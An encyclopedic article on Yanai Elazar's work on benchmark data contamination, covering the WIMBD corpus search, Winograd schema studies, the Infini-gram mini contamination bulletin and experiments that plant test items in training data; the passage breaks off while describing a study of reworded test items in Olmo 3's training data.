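# Yanai Elazar on benchmark data contamination

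## Yanai Elazar and the problem of test questions in training data

Yanai Elazar is a natural language processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University in Israel who studies the text used to train language models and how it shapes what the models do. He received his doctorate from Bar-Ilan in 2022 under Yoav Goldberg. His doctoral research was on common sense in language, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bar-Ilan doctoral student receives Google PhD Fellowship*. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and the University of Washington. There he led WIMBD, a search toolkit and a study of ten training corpora. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found questions from well-known benchmarks in several of those corpora. In August 2025 Elazar announced that he was returning to Bar-Ilan as an assistant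 professor.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Its makers usually reserve part of it, the test split, for scoring, and a model should not have seen that part in training. But developers first train a language model on a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and much of that text comes from automated crawls of the web, where people post and quote benchmarks. When benchmark data ends up in a model's training data, researchers call it data contamination.

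Suppose a school arithmetic benchmark includes this question: "Mira has 14 hens, and each lays five eggs a week. How many boxes of ten can she fill in a week?" The answer is 7. The benchmark's makers put their questions and answers on a public code site, a maths tutor copies this one into a blog post, and a crawler collects the post. A developer trains a model on the crawl, and when someone later asks the model the question, it answers 7. The model may have worked out 14 × 5 ÷ 10, or it may have completed a passage from its training data, but it gets the same point either way. If it completed the passage, its score is confounded, meaning that something other than the ability the benchmark was meant to measure has raised or lowered it, and in this case raised it.

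Benchmark makers have tried to prevent this with canary strings, unique markers placed in their files so that developers can filter out any page containing one. Two leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, could still reproduce such a marker, according to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. This is limited evidence that the models trained on benchmark files, because the marker also appears in ordinary writing about AI evaluation and Google filters benchmarks by other methods.

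### The argument in four premises

Elazar makes his argument in pieces, across papers and talks, mostly with co-authors. The numbering below is a reconstruction.

1. A model's behaviour derives from its training text.
2. Test items occur in that text.
3. A model that has seen test items can score higher on them without having the ability in question.
4. For a given model, only a search of its training corpus can settle whether this happened.

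The conclusion is that developers should open their corpora to search.

Elazar (2024) summarised the first premise as "Model ~ Data" in *What's In My Big Data?*, a talk at IBM in May. During training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the corpus as probable as possible. For a language model, this usually means maximising the sum of log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each word given the words before it. A well-trained model approximates the statistics of its corpus, so anyone who wants to know what it can and cannot do needs to know what the corpus contains.

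The general premise is hard to deny. It would be more useful if researchers could trace a particular ability to particular documents, but the evidence that they can is mixed. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rewriting History* using OLMo 2, an AI2 model family with public training data and public snapshots from the course of training. They picked facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", that the model first got right at a known point. They then replaced the documents that mention both terms (here, Paris and France) in the text just before that point, and repeated that stretch of training. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when they replaced every document that mentions either term, which made up 17.3% to 43.7% of the text.

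So training text does cause the knowledge, but the obvious way to find the relevant documents misses a good part of them. This is also a mild problem for premise 4, because even when a search finds no copy of a test item, other text in the corpus may have helped the model answer it.

Premise 2 can be checked by counting. Testing premise 3 requires experiments that plant test items in training data and measure the change in score. Premise 4 is the most contestable. Elazar and colleagues complain in the WIMBD paper that corpora are hard to analyze because they are not publicly released and because they are so large, and only developers can remove the first obstacle. But searching a corpus can only establish that it contains a test item. Finding out whether the item raised the score takes some comparison between items the model was trained on and items it was not. A safer wording of the premise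 would be that without the corpus, outsiders have no direct way to check what the model was trained on. In a July 2025 post, Elazar drew the practical conclusion that academia and the open-source community "should embrace transparency in data", whatever problems come with it.

### Winograd sentences

An early form of the argument appears in Elazar's doctoral work on Winograd schemas. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by knowing something about the world. A standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", it refers to the suitcase. The makers of these twin sentences choose a changing word that goes about equally well with either noun, so that a program cannot find the answer from word associations alone.

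Hector Levesque and colleagues used this pattern for the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) of 2012, a set of 273 expert-written items. They thought access to a large body of English text would help little, assuming that "answers to the questions have not yet been posted on the Web".

Programs struggled with the Winograd Schema Challenge for several years, until language models came close to human scores. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked how much of this progress reflected better common sense. They suspected that some of it came from loose scoring, accidental clues in the sentences ("artifacts"), and knowledge leaking in from large training sets.

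They first changed the scoring so that a model gets a point only if it resolves both twins, which cuts a guesser's expected score from 50% to 25%. Next they removed parts of the sentences. One version deletes the two nouns ("doesn't fit into because it is too large"), and another keeps only the clause with the pronoun ("because it is too large"). People should not be able to answer either version, so a model that beats chance over many such items is probably relying on accidental clues. They applied both methods to RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, after training it further on WinoGrande, a crowdsourced collection with about 40,000 Winograd-style training items.

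| Input to RoBERTa-large | WSC, single sentences | WSC, both twins | WinoGrande, single sentences | WinoGrande, both twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 89.71% | 79.41% | 71.49% | 58.45% |
| Nouns deleted | 60.72% | 40.35% | 53.07% | 31.05% |
| Pronoun clause only | 64.88% | 33.88% | 53.11% | 22.34% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Under the stricter rule, the model's score fell by about ten points on WSC and thirteen on WinoGrande. With the nouns removed, it still solved 40.35% of the WSC pairs, which is a lot for questions missing their subject matter. WinoGrande has fewer clues to the answer in the remaining text.

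Elazar and colleagues also tested six pretrained models without the extra training. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the word that differs between the twins, and had each model choose between the two options, such as "large" and "small". On WinoGrande, every model scored below the 25% chance level, with the best at 20.83%. A model can score below chance if it always prefers the same word, because it then gets one twin right and the other wrong, scoring 50% on single sentences and 0% on pairs. On WSC, however, two models scored far above chance, RoBERTa-large at 47.83% and ALBERT-xxlarge at 57.61%. The paper's main finding, that popular models perform at random, therefore depends on the WinoGrande results. Elazar and colleagues discount the WSC results because of the artifacts. Leakage would also explain those results, since people had been quoting WSC online for years,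 and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

They had only limited evidence of leakage itself. They noted that the training corpus of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, included some WSC questions, and advised taking its results on the test "with a grain of salt". The trophy sentence also looked suspicious because RoBERTa had resolved both twins in both of the broken versions, which random guessing would achieve one time in sixteen. They found the sentence on several websites, two of which were in the February 2019 release of Common Crawl, a public web archive that was reportedly a source of RoBERTa's training data. They could not trace it further because RoBERTa's developers had not published the training data, a problem that Premise 4 more or less generalises.

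A few months earlier, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) had studied the overlap more systematically in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*. OpenAI's check on GPT-3 had looked for test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, and had found a negligible effect. Emami and colleagues also looked for looser matches. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", they searched for sentences containing "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy" in that order, within ten words of each other. They ranked the results with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that gives rarer words more weight. An exact copy scored 43.0, and a sentence about a man who could not lift an unnamed heavy object scored 36.1. They ran the search over the corpora behind RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT and compared each model's accuracy on items with and without a match.

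On WSC, BERT got 79.2% of the 53 items with matches in its training text right and 69.5% of the other 220. RoBERTa, which had much more training text, had matches for 252 items and scored 91.7% on those, against 85.7% on the remaining 21. Emami and colleagues mark these gaps as statistically significant, but that is hard to reproduce from the counts. For BERT, 42 right of 53 against 153 of 220 gives a p-value of about 0.16 on an ordinary chi-squared test. The consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence than any single gap, since both models did better on matched items on WSC, on WinoGrande and on an older set of student-written items. On a new test set that Emami and colleagues drew from Reddit comments, a source they chose to avoid the training corpora, the gap shrank to about two points for BERT and disappeared for RoBERTa.

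Oddly, exact copies did not seem to help. At the strictest cut-off, where most of the WSC matches were verbatim, RoBERTa's advantage became a deficit of 2.6 points. Emami and colleagues' explanation is that a copy of the question leaves the pronoun ambiguous, whereas "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" reveals the answer. The explanation is good, but the data are thin (BERT showed the opposite pattern, on six items). If it is right, premise 3 depends on what leaked, since a corpus can contain a test question without its answer, or the substance of the answer in other words. The later study *soft contamination* examines the second possibility with Olmo 3, a newer AI2 model, and treats reworded test items as a possible confound in their own right.

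Emami and colleagues themselves raise a simpler explanation, that the matched items may just be easier. Everyday situations plausibly produce both common sentences and easy questions, in which case accuracy would rise with overlap even if no model had memorised anything. Both models also stayed above chance on most of the unmatched items.

BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have about 335 million parameters each, which is tiny by present standards. Their failures are no guide to what current systems can do, but the problem of interpretation remains.

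### Confounds other than contamination

Artifacts and leakage can both inflate a Winograd score, but only leakage is contamination. Decontamination, the removal of benchmark items from a corpus before training, would deal with leaked copies but leave the artifacts in place.

Elazar has also worked on a confound that doesn't involve leaked tests. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined whether Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written prompts, exaggerates the gender imbalances in its training images. For each of 62 occupations, they measured the percentage of women among generated images (G) and among training images whose captions name the occupation (T). They defined amplification as |G − 50| − |T − 50|, or how much further the generated images are from an even split than the training images. For engineers,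 women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. Amplification averaged 12.57 points across all occupations and four prompts.

That result is puzzling because the model is trained to fit its data. The captions largely explain it. About 60% of them state the person's gender, and caption writers tend to mention it when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The researchers' prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mention gender. Among training images of engineers whose captions had no gender words, 10% showed women, the same percentage as in the model's output.

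Seshadri and colleagues then redid the comparison with captions that looked more like the prompts. Leaving out captions with gender words lowered average amplification to 8.66 points, choosing the captions closest in meaning to the prompts lowered it to 6.76, and doing both lowered it to 4.35. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, 0.68 points remained. Some amplification is still unexplained, since two of the four prompts gave results that differed significantly from zero even with both corrections.

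Most of the original 12.57 points came from comparing unlike things, and decontamination would not have changed that. Seshadri and colleagues could find the mismatch because LAION, the collection of captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion, is public, and they searched it with WIMBD. They could not search the training data of CLIP, the separate model that encodes Stable Diffusion's prompts, because that data is not public, so they could not say how much of the remaining bias came from it.

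## How "What's In My Big Data?" measured contamination and what it found

WIMBD can directly check only premise 2, that test items occur in training text. Elazar and colleagues searched four of its ten corpora for the test questions of 82 datasets. They found one benchmark in full, several in large part and some not at all. Results for the same benchmark often differed greatly between corpora.

### The search

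The four corpora are:

- C4, a filtered web crawl that Google used to train its T5 models (839 GB)
- OSCAR, another web crawl (3.3 TB)
- The Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, code, emails and other sources, and the training text of the Pythia models (1.4 TB)
- RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training data of Meta's LLaMA (5.6 TB)

Meta kept LLaMA's actual data private, so a match in RedPajama is direct evidence only about models trained on RedPajama itself.

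Elazar and colleagues loaded each corpus into Elasticsearch, a search engine that records which documents each word appears in, so it can find a sentence without reading the whole corpus. They took the test questions from PromptSource, a public collection of prompts that covered 279 datasets in May 2023. They kept 82 of these datasets, after dropping those they could not download automatically, those without a test split, and those with only one input per item.

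"What's In My Big Data?" counts a test item as contaminated if all of its inputs appear word for word in a single document, and reports the percentage of the test split that is contaminated.

Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) illustrates the reason for requiring two inputs. Each item has a short passage and a hypothesis, and the model decides whether the passage implies the hypothesis. The passage might well be on the web for ordinary reasons, as might a film review from a single-input test of sentiment. But if a document contains both the passage and its hypothesis, it probably comes from the benchmark.

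The search ignores the answers because some datasets don't publish them and others write them in different ways (an RTE answer can be "entailment" or 0). It also ignores the order of the inputs and the distance between them, since people who copy a benchmark may rearrange the fields or separate them differently. PromptSource was the only large collection that Elazar and colleagues could process automatically, because it separates a task's inputs from other fields such as metadata.

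The search found 159 of the 273 Winograd Schema Challenge items (58.24%) in RedPajama, 88 in The Pile, 83 in OSCAR and 80 (29.30%) in C4. The looser search by Emami and colleagues had found matches for 252 of the same items, but in a different corpus, RoBERTa's training text.

These percentages don't show how many times each item occurs. About half of the documents in RedPajama are duplicates, so a model may have seen some of the 159 items many times and others only once.

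### The results

The table gives the percentage of test items found in each corpus, for eight of the 82 datasets.

| Benchmark | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 100.00 |
| RTE | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 67.47 |
| WiC | 64.43 | 49.43 | 18.57 | 60.21 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 29.30 | 30.40 | 32.23 | 58.24 |
| SICK | 0.31 | 0.18 | 4.79 | 52.61 |
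| LIAR | 29.23 | 13.95 | 10.91 | 45.05 |
| AESLC | 1.57 | 0.31 | 45.49 | 0.10 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

COPA tests causal reasoning. A model reads a sentence such as "The street was wet" and picks the more plausible cause from two options. All 500 of COPA's test items are in RedPajama, and no other corpus has more than six. Similarly, about two thirds of RTE's items are in RedPajama, and almost none are in the other corpora.

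Copied dataset files would explain this pattern. RedPajama includes a lot of code from GitHub, where people often store datasets next to their programs, and a single file with a whole test split would produce a match for every item in it. This is a guess, because Elazar and colleagues don't trace the matching documents. The Pile also includes GitHub code but contains hardly any of COPA, so the difference would have to come from which repositories each corpus includes.

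AESLC, a benchmark for writing email subject lines, got into The Pile by another route. Zhang and Tetreault (2019), in *This Email Could Save Your Life*, built it from a public set of 517,401 emails by Enron employees, and The Pile also includes the Enron emails. Nearly half of the test split therefore ended up in the corpus without anyone having to copy the benchmark. A canary string in the benchmark's files would not have prevented this.

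WinoGrande does not appear in any of the four corpora. That fits the 2021 finding that models without extra training did no better than chance on it. But WinoGrande's sentences have a blank where the answer goes, so an exact match would miss a page that prints the completed sentence.

Some of the paper's summary figures need correcting. Elazar and colleagues chart 15 datasets for which at least one corpus contains 5% or more of the test split, but the 15 rows in their full results cover only 11 distinct datasets. RTE appears twice because it belongs to both GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks. STS-B, SICK and a diagnostic set called AX also appear twice, under different names. Elazar and colleagues also write that eight datasets have more than 50% of their test split in RedPajama, but the full results show seven, or five without repeats.

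The statement that the other 67 datasets "do not appear" in the corpora is more misleading, because only 19 of the 82 rows are zero in all four corpora. The other 48 of the 67 have some matches but stay below 5%, with the highest at 4.28% (XSum, a news summarisation benchmark, in RedPajama).

A few matches may not matter much. If a model would get a fraction *a* of the items right without contamination, and a share *c* of the items is contaminated and of average difficulty, memorising all the contaminated items adds at most *c*(1 − *a*) to the score. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, contamination of 5% could add at most one percentage point, while RTE's 67.47% could add up to 13.5. The 5% cut-off is therefore reasonable for deciding which benchmarks to worry about, although one point can change the order of two closely matched models.

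### What a match proves

Elazar and colleagues describe their figure as an upper bound on exact-match contamination. The true figure may be lower because the search can count an item whose inputs merely appear on the same page, even if nobody copied the item.

WiC is the most likely case of this. Each item has two sentences that share a word, and the model decides whether the word means the same thing in both. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) took the sentences from usage examples in the lexical resources WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary. An online dictionary's entry for "bed" might give one example about a river and another about sleeping. If WiC pairs those two sentences, any copy of the entry counts as a match.

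The distribution of matches across the corpora supports this explanation. Matches for COPA and RTE are concentrated in RedPajama, as one would expect if someone had uploaded a file. But WiC has many matches in all four corpora, and the most in C4, which consists of ordinary web pages. Matches for LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, are also spread across all four, perhaps for a similar reason.

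The WiC matches are not clearly false positives, however. Dictionaries usually group their examples by meaning, so the entry for "bed" contains both sentences and more or less shows whether they use the word in the same sense. A model trained on that entry has had the answer in its training text, even though nobody copied the benchmark.

For most of the other datasets, a match doesn't show whether the model saw the answer. In an earlier study of C4, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) distinguished input contamination, where only the question is in the corpus, from input-and-label contamination, where the answer is there too. They considered a test set unsuitable for evaluating the model if its labels are in the corpus, and thought input contamination can also mislead, but less directly.

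WIMBD combines the two, which matters for its most striking results. GLUE and SuperGLUE publish their test questions without answers, so a copy of their files would reveal only the questions. Older releases of some of these tasks do include answers. Each AESLC item contains only an email and its subject line, which is the answer. For AESLC to pass the two-input filter, the subject line must have counted as an input, in which case the AESLC matches do include the answers.

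Contamination in general may be higher than this figure, because an exact-match search misses an item if a single word has changed or someone has paraphrased it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) investigates the problem of paraphrase. Even without paraphrase, the matching rule can greatly change the result. WIMBD found none of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, in The Pile, and only 0.06% of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024), which also counts partial overlaps, reports substantial contamination of both in the same corpus.

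Elazar and colleagues advise anyone evaluating a model trained on an existing corpus to leave out the contaminated benchmarks, and say that anyone building a new corpus can use WIMBD to decontaminate it. When someone is cleaning a new corpus, a false match in the search does little harm, because losing a dictionary page hardly affects a corpus of several terabytes, but a missed paraphrase stays in. When someone is choosing benchmarks for an existing model, a false match could lead them to discard a good test.

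Their statement that the matches make benchmarks like GLUE and SuperGLUE "unusable for fair model evaluation" is too broad. In RedPajama, the search found 67.47% of RTE but only about 2% of MNLI, a much larger GLUE task. In C4, it found 0.2% of RTE. A researcher could also drop the matched items and score a model on the rest, which for RTE in RedPajama is nearly a third of the test split.

### Newer benchmarks and the Infini-gram mini bulletin

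Elazar and colleagues first posted the WIMBD paper in October 2023, when many of its 82 benchmarks were already old. COPA, for example, dates from 2011. The 82 do not include MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) or GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), which are much more widely reported.

A public bulletin covers both of these and 22 others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the search system described in *Infini-gram mini*. Its index is only 44% the size of the text, whereas an Elasticsearch index is about twice the size of the text. They used it to index 83 TB, including several monthly releases of Common Crawl from 2025.

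Their method differs from WIMBD's. Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, describes it in detail. For each test item, they take the question, or the passage if the task is reading comprehension. They cut it into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at each word, and calculate the share of pieces that occur anywhere in the corpus:

η = (number of pieces found at least once) / (total number of pieces)

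An item is "dirty" if η is at least 80%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "clean" below 20%. The bulletin reports the percentage of dirty items in a sample of up to 1,000 per benchmark.

The invented question about Mira's hens has 95 characters, which gives 11 pieces. Suppose a website has the same question with 15 hens instead of 14, and no other page has it. The three pieces that contain the number fail to match, so η is 8/11, or 73%, and the item is suspicious. Suppose instead that the website keeps the 14 hens but writes "five eggs per week" instead of "five eggs a week". Ten of the 11 pieces span the changed word, so η falls to 9% and the item counts as clean. In a long passage, the same edit would hardly affect the result.

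The bulletin's method is looser than WIMBD's for long texts, because up to a fifth of the pieces can be missing, but it is nearly as strict for short ones. It also checks only one field, and the pieces can come from different documents. The two sets of percentages are therefore not comparable, and a higher figure in the bulletin does not mean contamination has increased since WIMBD.

These are some of the dirty rates, in percent, from Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. DCLM-baseline is filtered web text up to 2022, and the last three columns are unfiltered Common Crawl releases. June 2025 is the newest release listed.

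| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | April 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 28.4 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
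| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WinoGrande | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Some of the zeros are uninformative. The Pile's text ends in 2020, so it could not contain benchmarks published later, such as GSM8K or AIME 2024. For SQuAD, the search looked for the passages, which come from Wikipedia, so a match shows that the crawl contains the Wikipedia text but does not show whether it contains SQuAD's questions.

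The method also produces a few matches that can't be leaks. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark from 2025, has a dirty rate of 0.3% in DCLM-baseline, whose text ends about three years earlier. Presumably a few of the exam's questions reuse older wording.

The MMLU figure for DCLM-baseline is probably the most important in the table, because developers train on that corpus and it contains more than a quarter of the sampled questions almost word for word. Developers normally filter Common Crawl releases before training on them. They also tend to combine many releases, so a benchmark that is nearly absent from the April release but widespread in the May release can still end up in the training data.

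Xu and colleagues traced several matches to their sources. AIME questions came from a website that publishes past papers, a GPQA question from a blog post that quoted it with permission, and an MMLU question from a site with multiple-choice quizzes. They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the text around each match and judge whether it contained the answer. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items had both the question and the correct answer in the benchmark's own wording, and another 10.9% had the question without the answer. In the January 2025 crawl, the shares were 58% and 30.2%. About 1% to 3% were false positives, such as a match for "Where do you buy vegetables?" in an unrelated dialogue.

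GSM8K accounts for some of the matches without answers. Its dirty rate in the January crawl was about 5%, and most of those matches came from a dataset made from GSM8K to test whether models can spot mistakes. That dataset contains the original questions with deliberately wrong working and final answers. Xu and colleagues don't give the source of the jump to 74.2% in May. If it was a similar dataset, a model trained on that crawl would have seen most of GSM8K's questions, but not necessarily with the right answers.

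## When contamination changes a benchmark score

Under premise 3, contamination can raise a score. This requires a model to get a test item right that it would otherwise have got wrong. Experimental results differ on how often this happens.

Suppose a share *c* of a benchmark's items is contaminated, and a model gets a fraction *a* of the clean items right and *b* of the contaminated ones. Its score is

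(1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*

If 30% of a benchmark's items are contaminated (*c* = 0.3), and a model gets 60% of the clean items right (*a* = 0.6) and 90% of the contaminated ones (*b* = 0.9), its score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. If the model would have got 60% of the contaminated items right without seeing them in training, its score would have been 0.60, so contamination raised it by 9 percentage points. Under the same assumption, the inflation for any values is *c*(*b* − *a*).

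That calculation assumes the two groups of items are equally difficult. The contaminated items may be easier than the rest, as with the matched Winograd items, or they may be harder. If they are easy and the model would have got 90% of them right anyway, there is no inflation. If they are hard and it would have got only 30% right, its true score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51, and the inflation is 18 points. The values of *a*, *b* and *c* are the same in all three cases.

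Researchers sometimes try to avoid this problem by rewriting the questions and checking whether the score drops. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues examined this strategy on an addition task in a paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Data Contamination (CONDA)* (Sainz, García Ferrero and colleagues, 2024), which Elazar co-edited. A rewritten question can be harder than the original, which exaggerates the drop, or easier, which can hide the contamination altogether.

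### Test data in the corpus, but no gain

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, ran what they believed to be the first controlled experiment on the size of the effect. They trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text mixed with copies of SST-5, a benchmark in which a model rates the sentiment of film-review sentences on a five-point scale. They split their test items at random, so the halves should be about equally difficult, and put only one half into the corpus, with the answers. Then they trained each model further on SST-5's training set, as was usual at the time, and compared its scores on the two halves.

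They measured memorisation and exploitation. Memorisation is how much better a model predicts the labels of seen items than of unseen ones, straight after pretraining. Exploitation is the same gap after the further training, when the model takes the test. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia, memorisation was 15 points but exploitation was less than one point, so the model had retained something about the labels but it barely improved the test score.

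With 200 copies in only 60 million tokens, though, memorisation was 60 points and exploitation almost 40. Exploitation also depended on timing: copies in the first third of training produced up to 17 points, while copies in the last third produced none. The lack of exploitation was therefore specific to certain conditions. BERT is also a poor guide to current models. It learns by predicting hidden words, and only 15% are hidden, so it often reads a test item without having to predict the label, whereas GPT-style models predict every word. When Magar and Schwartz hid the label more often, both memorisation and exploitation rose.

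In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues studied unplanned contamination. They compared 13 benchmarks with the training text of four Llama 1 models (7 to 65 billion parameters) and three Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion). For each model and benchmark, they calculated an "estimated performance gain", which is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on its clean items. In the notation above, this is *c*(*b* − *a*), so it has the same problem with difficulty. They describe their analysis as correlational.

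For COPA and for SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, they flagged up to about half of the items but found no significant gain in any of the seven models. WIMBD found all of COPA in RedPajama, the reconstruction of Llama's corpus. This is the best evidence that a benchmark can have a very high contamination count without an inflated score. But COPA is small. With 250 clean items and 85% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so a gain of three or four points could easily go undetected.

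Other benchmarks showed large gains. The 65-billion-parameter Llama gained an estimated 18 points on HumanEval, 25 on Big Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The larger Pythia models gained roughly 2 to 8 points.

The estimates depend heavily on the matching rule. When Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues looked for shared runs of ten tokens, 33.8% of PIQA's items had some match in Llama's corpus. With runs of eight tokens, 67.9% did, and the estimated gain was also higher. For GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark MBPP, they found a significant gain with only one of their four measures, which calculates how much of the item the longest single match covers. They concluded that developers had underestimated the effect in many model releases, probably because their searches missed too much.

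But their method tends to produce high estimates, so the figures of 18 and 25 points may well be too high. For each model and benchmark, they chose the measure and cut-off that gave the most significant gain, assuming that a good measure of contamination is one that finds an effect. They acknowledge that a rule that merely picked out easy questions could pass the same test. Some of the chosen cut-offs are also very low. An MMLU question counts as contaminated for Llama if its longest match covers about 8% of it, and a match that short could easily be a stock phrase.

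Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination as inflated performance that does not generalise. A benchmark that is in the corpus but does not raise the score is then not contaminated, and premise 3 is true by definition. This definition suits people who want to compare models, but anyone studying how often presence in the corpus leads to inflation needs a separate term for that presence.

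### Planting test items

Researchers who plant test items themselves know which items the model has seen and how often.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test split. The split has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, and a model has to write out a solution instead of picking an option. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to the score. The score rose sharply at around 100 copies, and with the most copies the models answered nearly every problem correctly.

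When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the 344-million-parameter models scored 0.04% or less, however many copies of the originals they had trained on, so they hadn't learned any mathematics. They also reproduced memorised solutions less reliably at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the choice of each token more random, cut the score by a factor of up to 40 in models trained on 1,000 copies. Scores fell most on long solutions because each extra token is another chance for an error. A model that reproduces each token correctly with probability 0.99 gets through 100 tokens without an error 37% of the time, but through 400 tokens only 2% of the time.

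The MATH test split has about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training text. The same share of a 30-trillion-token corpus would be more than 400,000 copies, which is more than an accidental leak is likely to add. But share may be the wrong measure, because larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. The score is also an imprecise measure of contamination's effect. A single copy made nearly all the models predict the reference solutions better than extrapolation suggests they would after unlimited training on the clean corpus.

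Later training can undo some of the effect of contamination. Training on fresh text diluted it. Further training on MATH's training problems, which normally helps, made models that had seen more than 10 copies of the test set worse at predicting the test solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that these models were forgetting what they had memorised.

Divyansh Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used much larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and controlled for difficulty more tightly. Singh created 2,048 small programming tasks with four options each. The right option depends on an arbitrary fact that appears nowhere in the task, so a model that has not been exposed to the fact can only guess. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. One was trained on the answers to half of the tasks and the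 other on the answers to the rest, so every task has a result with exposure and one without.

Exposure raised accuracy from about 25%, the chance level, by these amounts:

| Model | SQL tasks | Python tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +3.2 points | +7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.7 points | +4.3 points |

The gains are modest for adapters trained on each answer 64 times, but their size depends partly on the settings. Singh applied the adapters at scales of 0.28 to 0.44 and ran Gemma on the SQL tasks at a temperature of 1.8, both of which would tend to weaken recall. The exposure also came after pretraining, and Singh does not present it as an estimate of the effect of leaks from the web. The experiment is much better evidence that exposure raises scores than of the size of the increase.

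Singh's gains were still 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording, whereas those in the MATH experiment disappeared. This is probably because all versions of a given task in Singh's experiment keep the same identifying key and the model only has to recall one value, while in the MATH experiment it had to reproduce a whole solution.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, asked how to remove the inflation from a score. They used two 8-billion-parameter models from the Hubble family, both trained on 500 billion tokens. One was also trained on items from five benchmarks, including MMLU and WinoGrande, with each item inserted up to 256 times. The other model's score shows what the first would have scored without those items. The number of copies mattered here too, since items inserted once were hard to tell from unseen ones, while those inserted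 64 times or more were almost unmistakable.

Wei and colleagues built test sets of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, and tried to recover the clean score. When the contaminated items were chosen at random, leaving them out worked. When they were the easy ones, there was little to correct, because the model would have got them right anyway. When they were the hard ones, leaving them out made the test easier, so the score was still too high. This is a problem for anyone who scores a model only on the items WIMBD does not flag.

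Their alternative is to adjust each item. Let *p* be the estimated probability that the item is contaminated, *q* the estimated probability that the model would have got it right otherwise, and *y* the observed result (1 or 0). The item then counts as

*pq* + (1 − *p*)*y*

A correct answer with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5 counts as 0.6 instead of 1. To calibrate *p*, a developer would "spike" the training data by inserting test items at known rates. About ten items are enough for the simplest methods, but outsiders cannot do this.

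### Same meaning, different words

All these experiments plant the benchmark's own text or known facts about it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for training text that means the same as a test item but is worded differently. They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages. They used an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then used a language model to check whether the closest matches were real duplicates.

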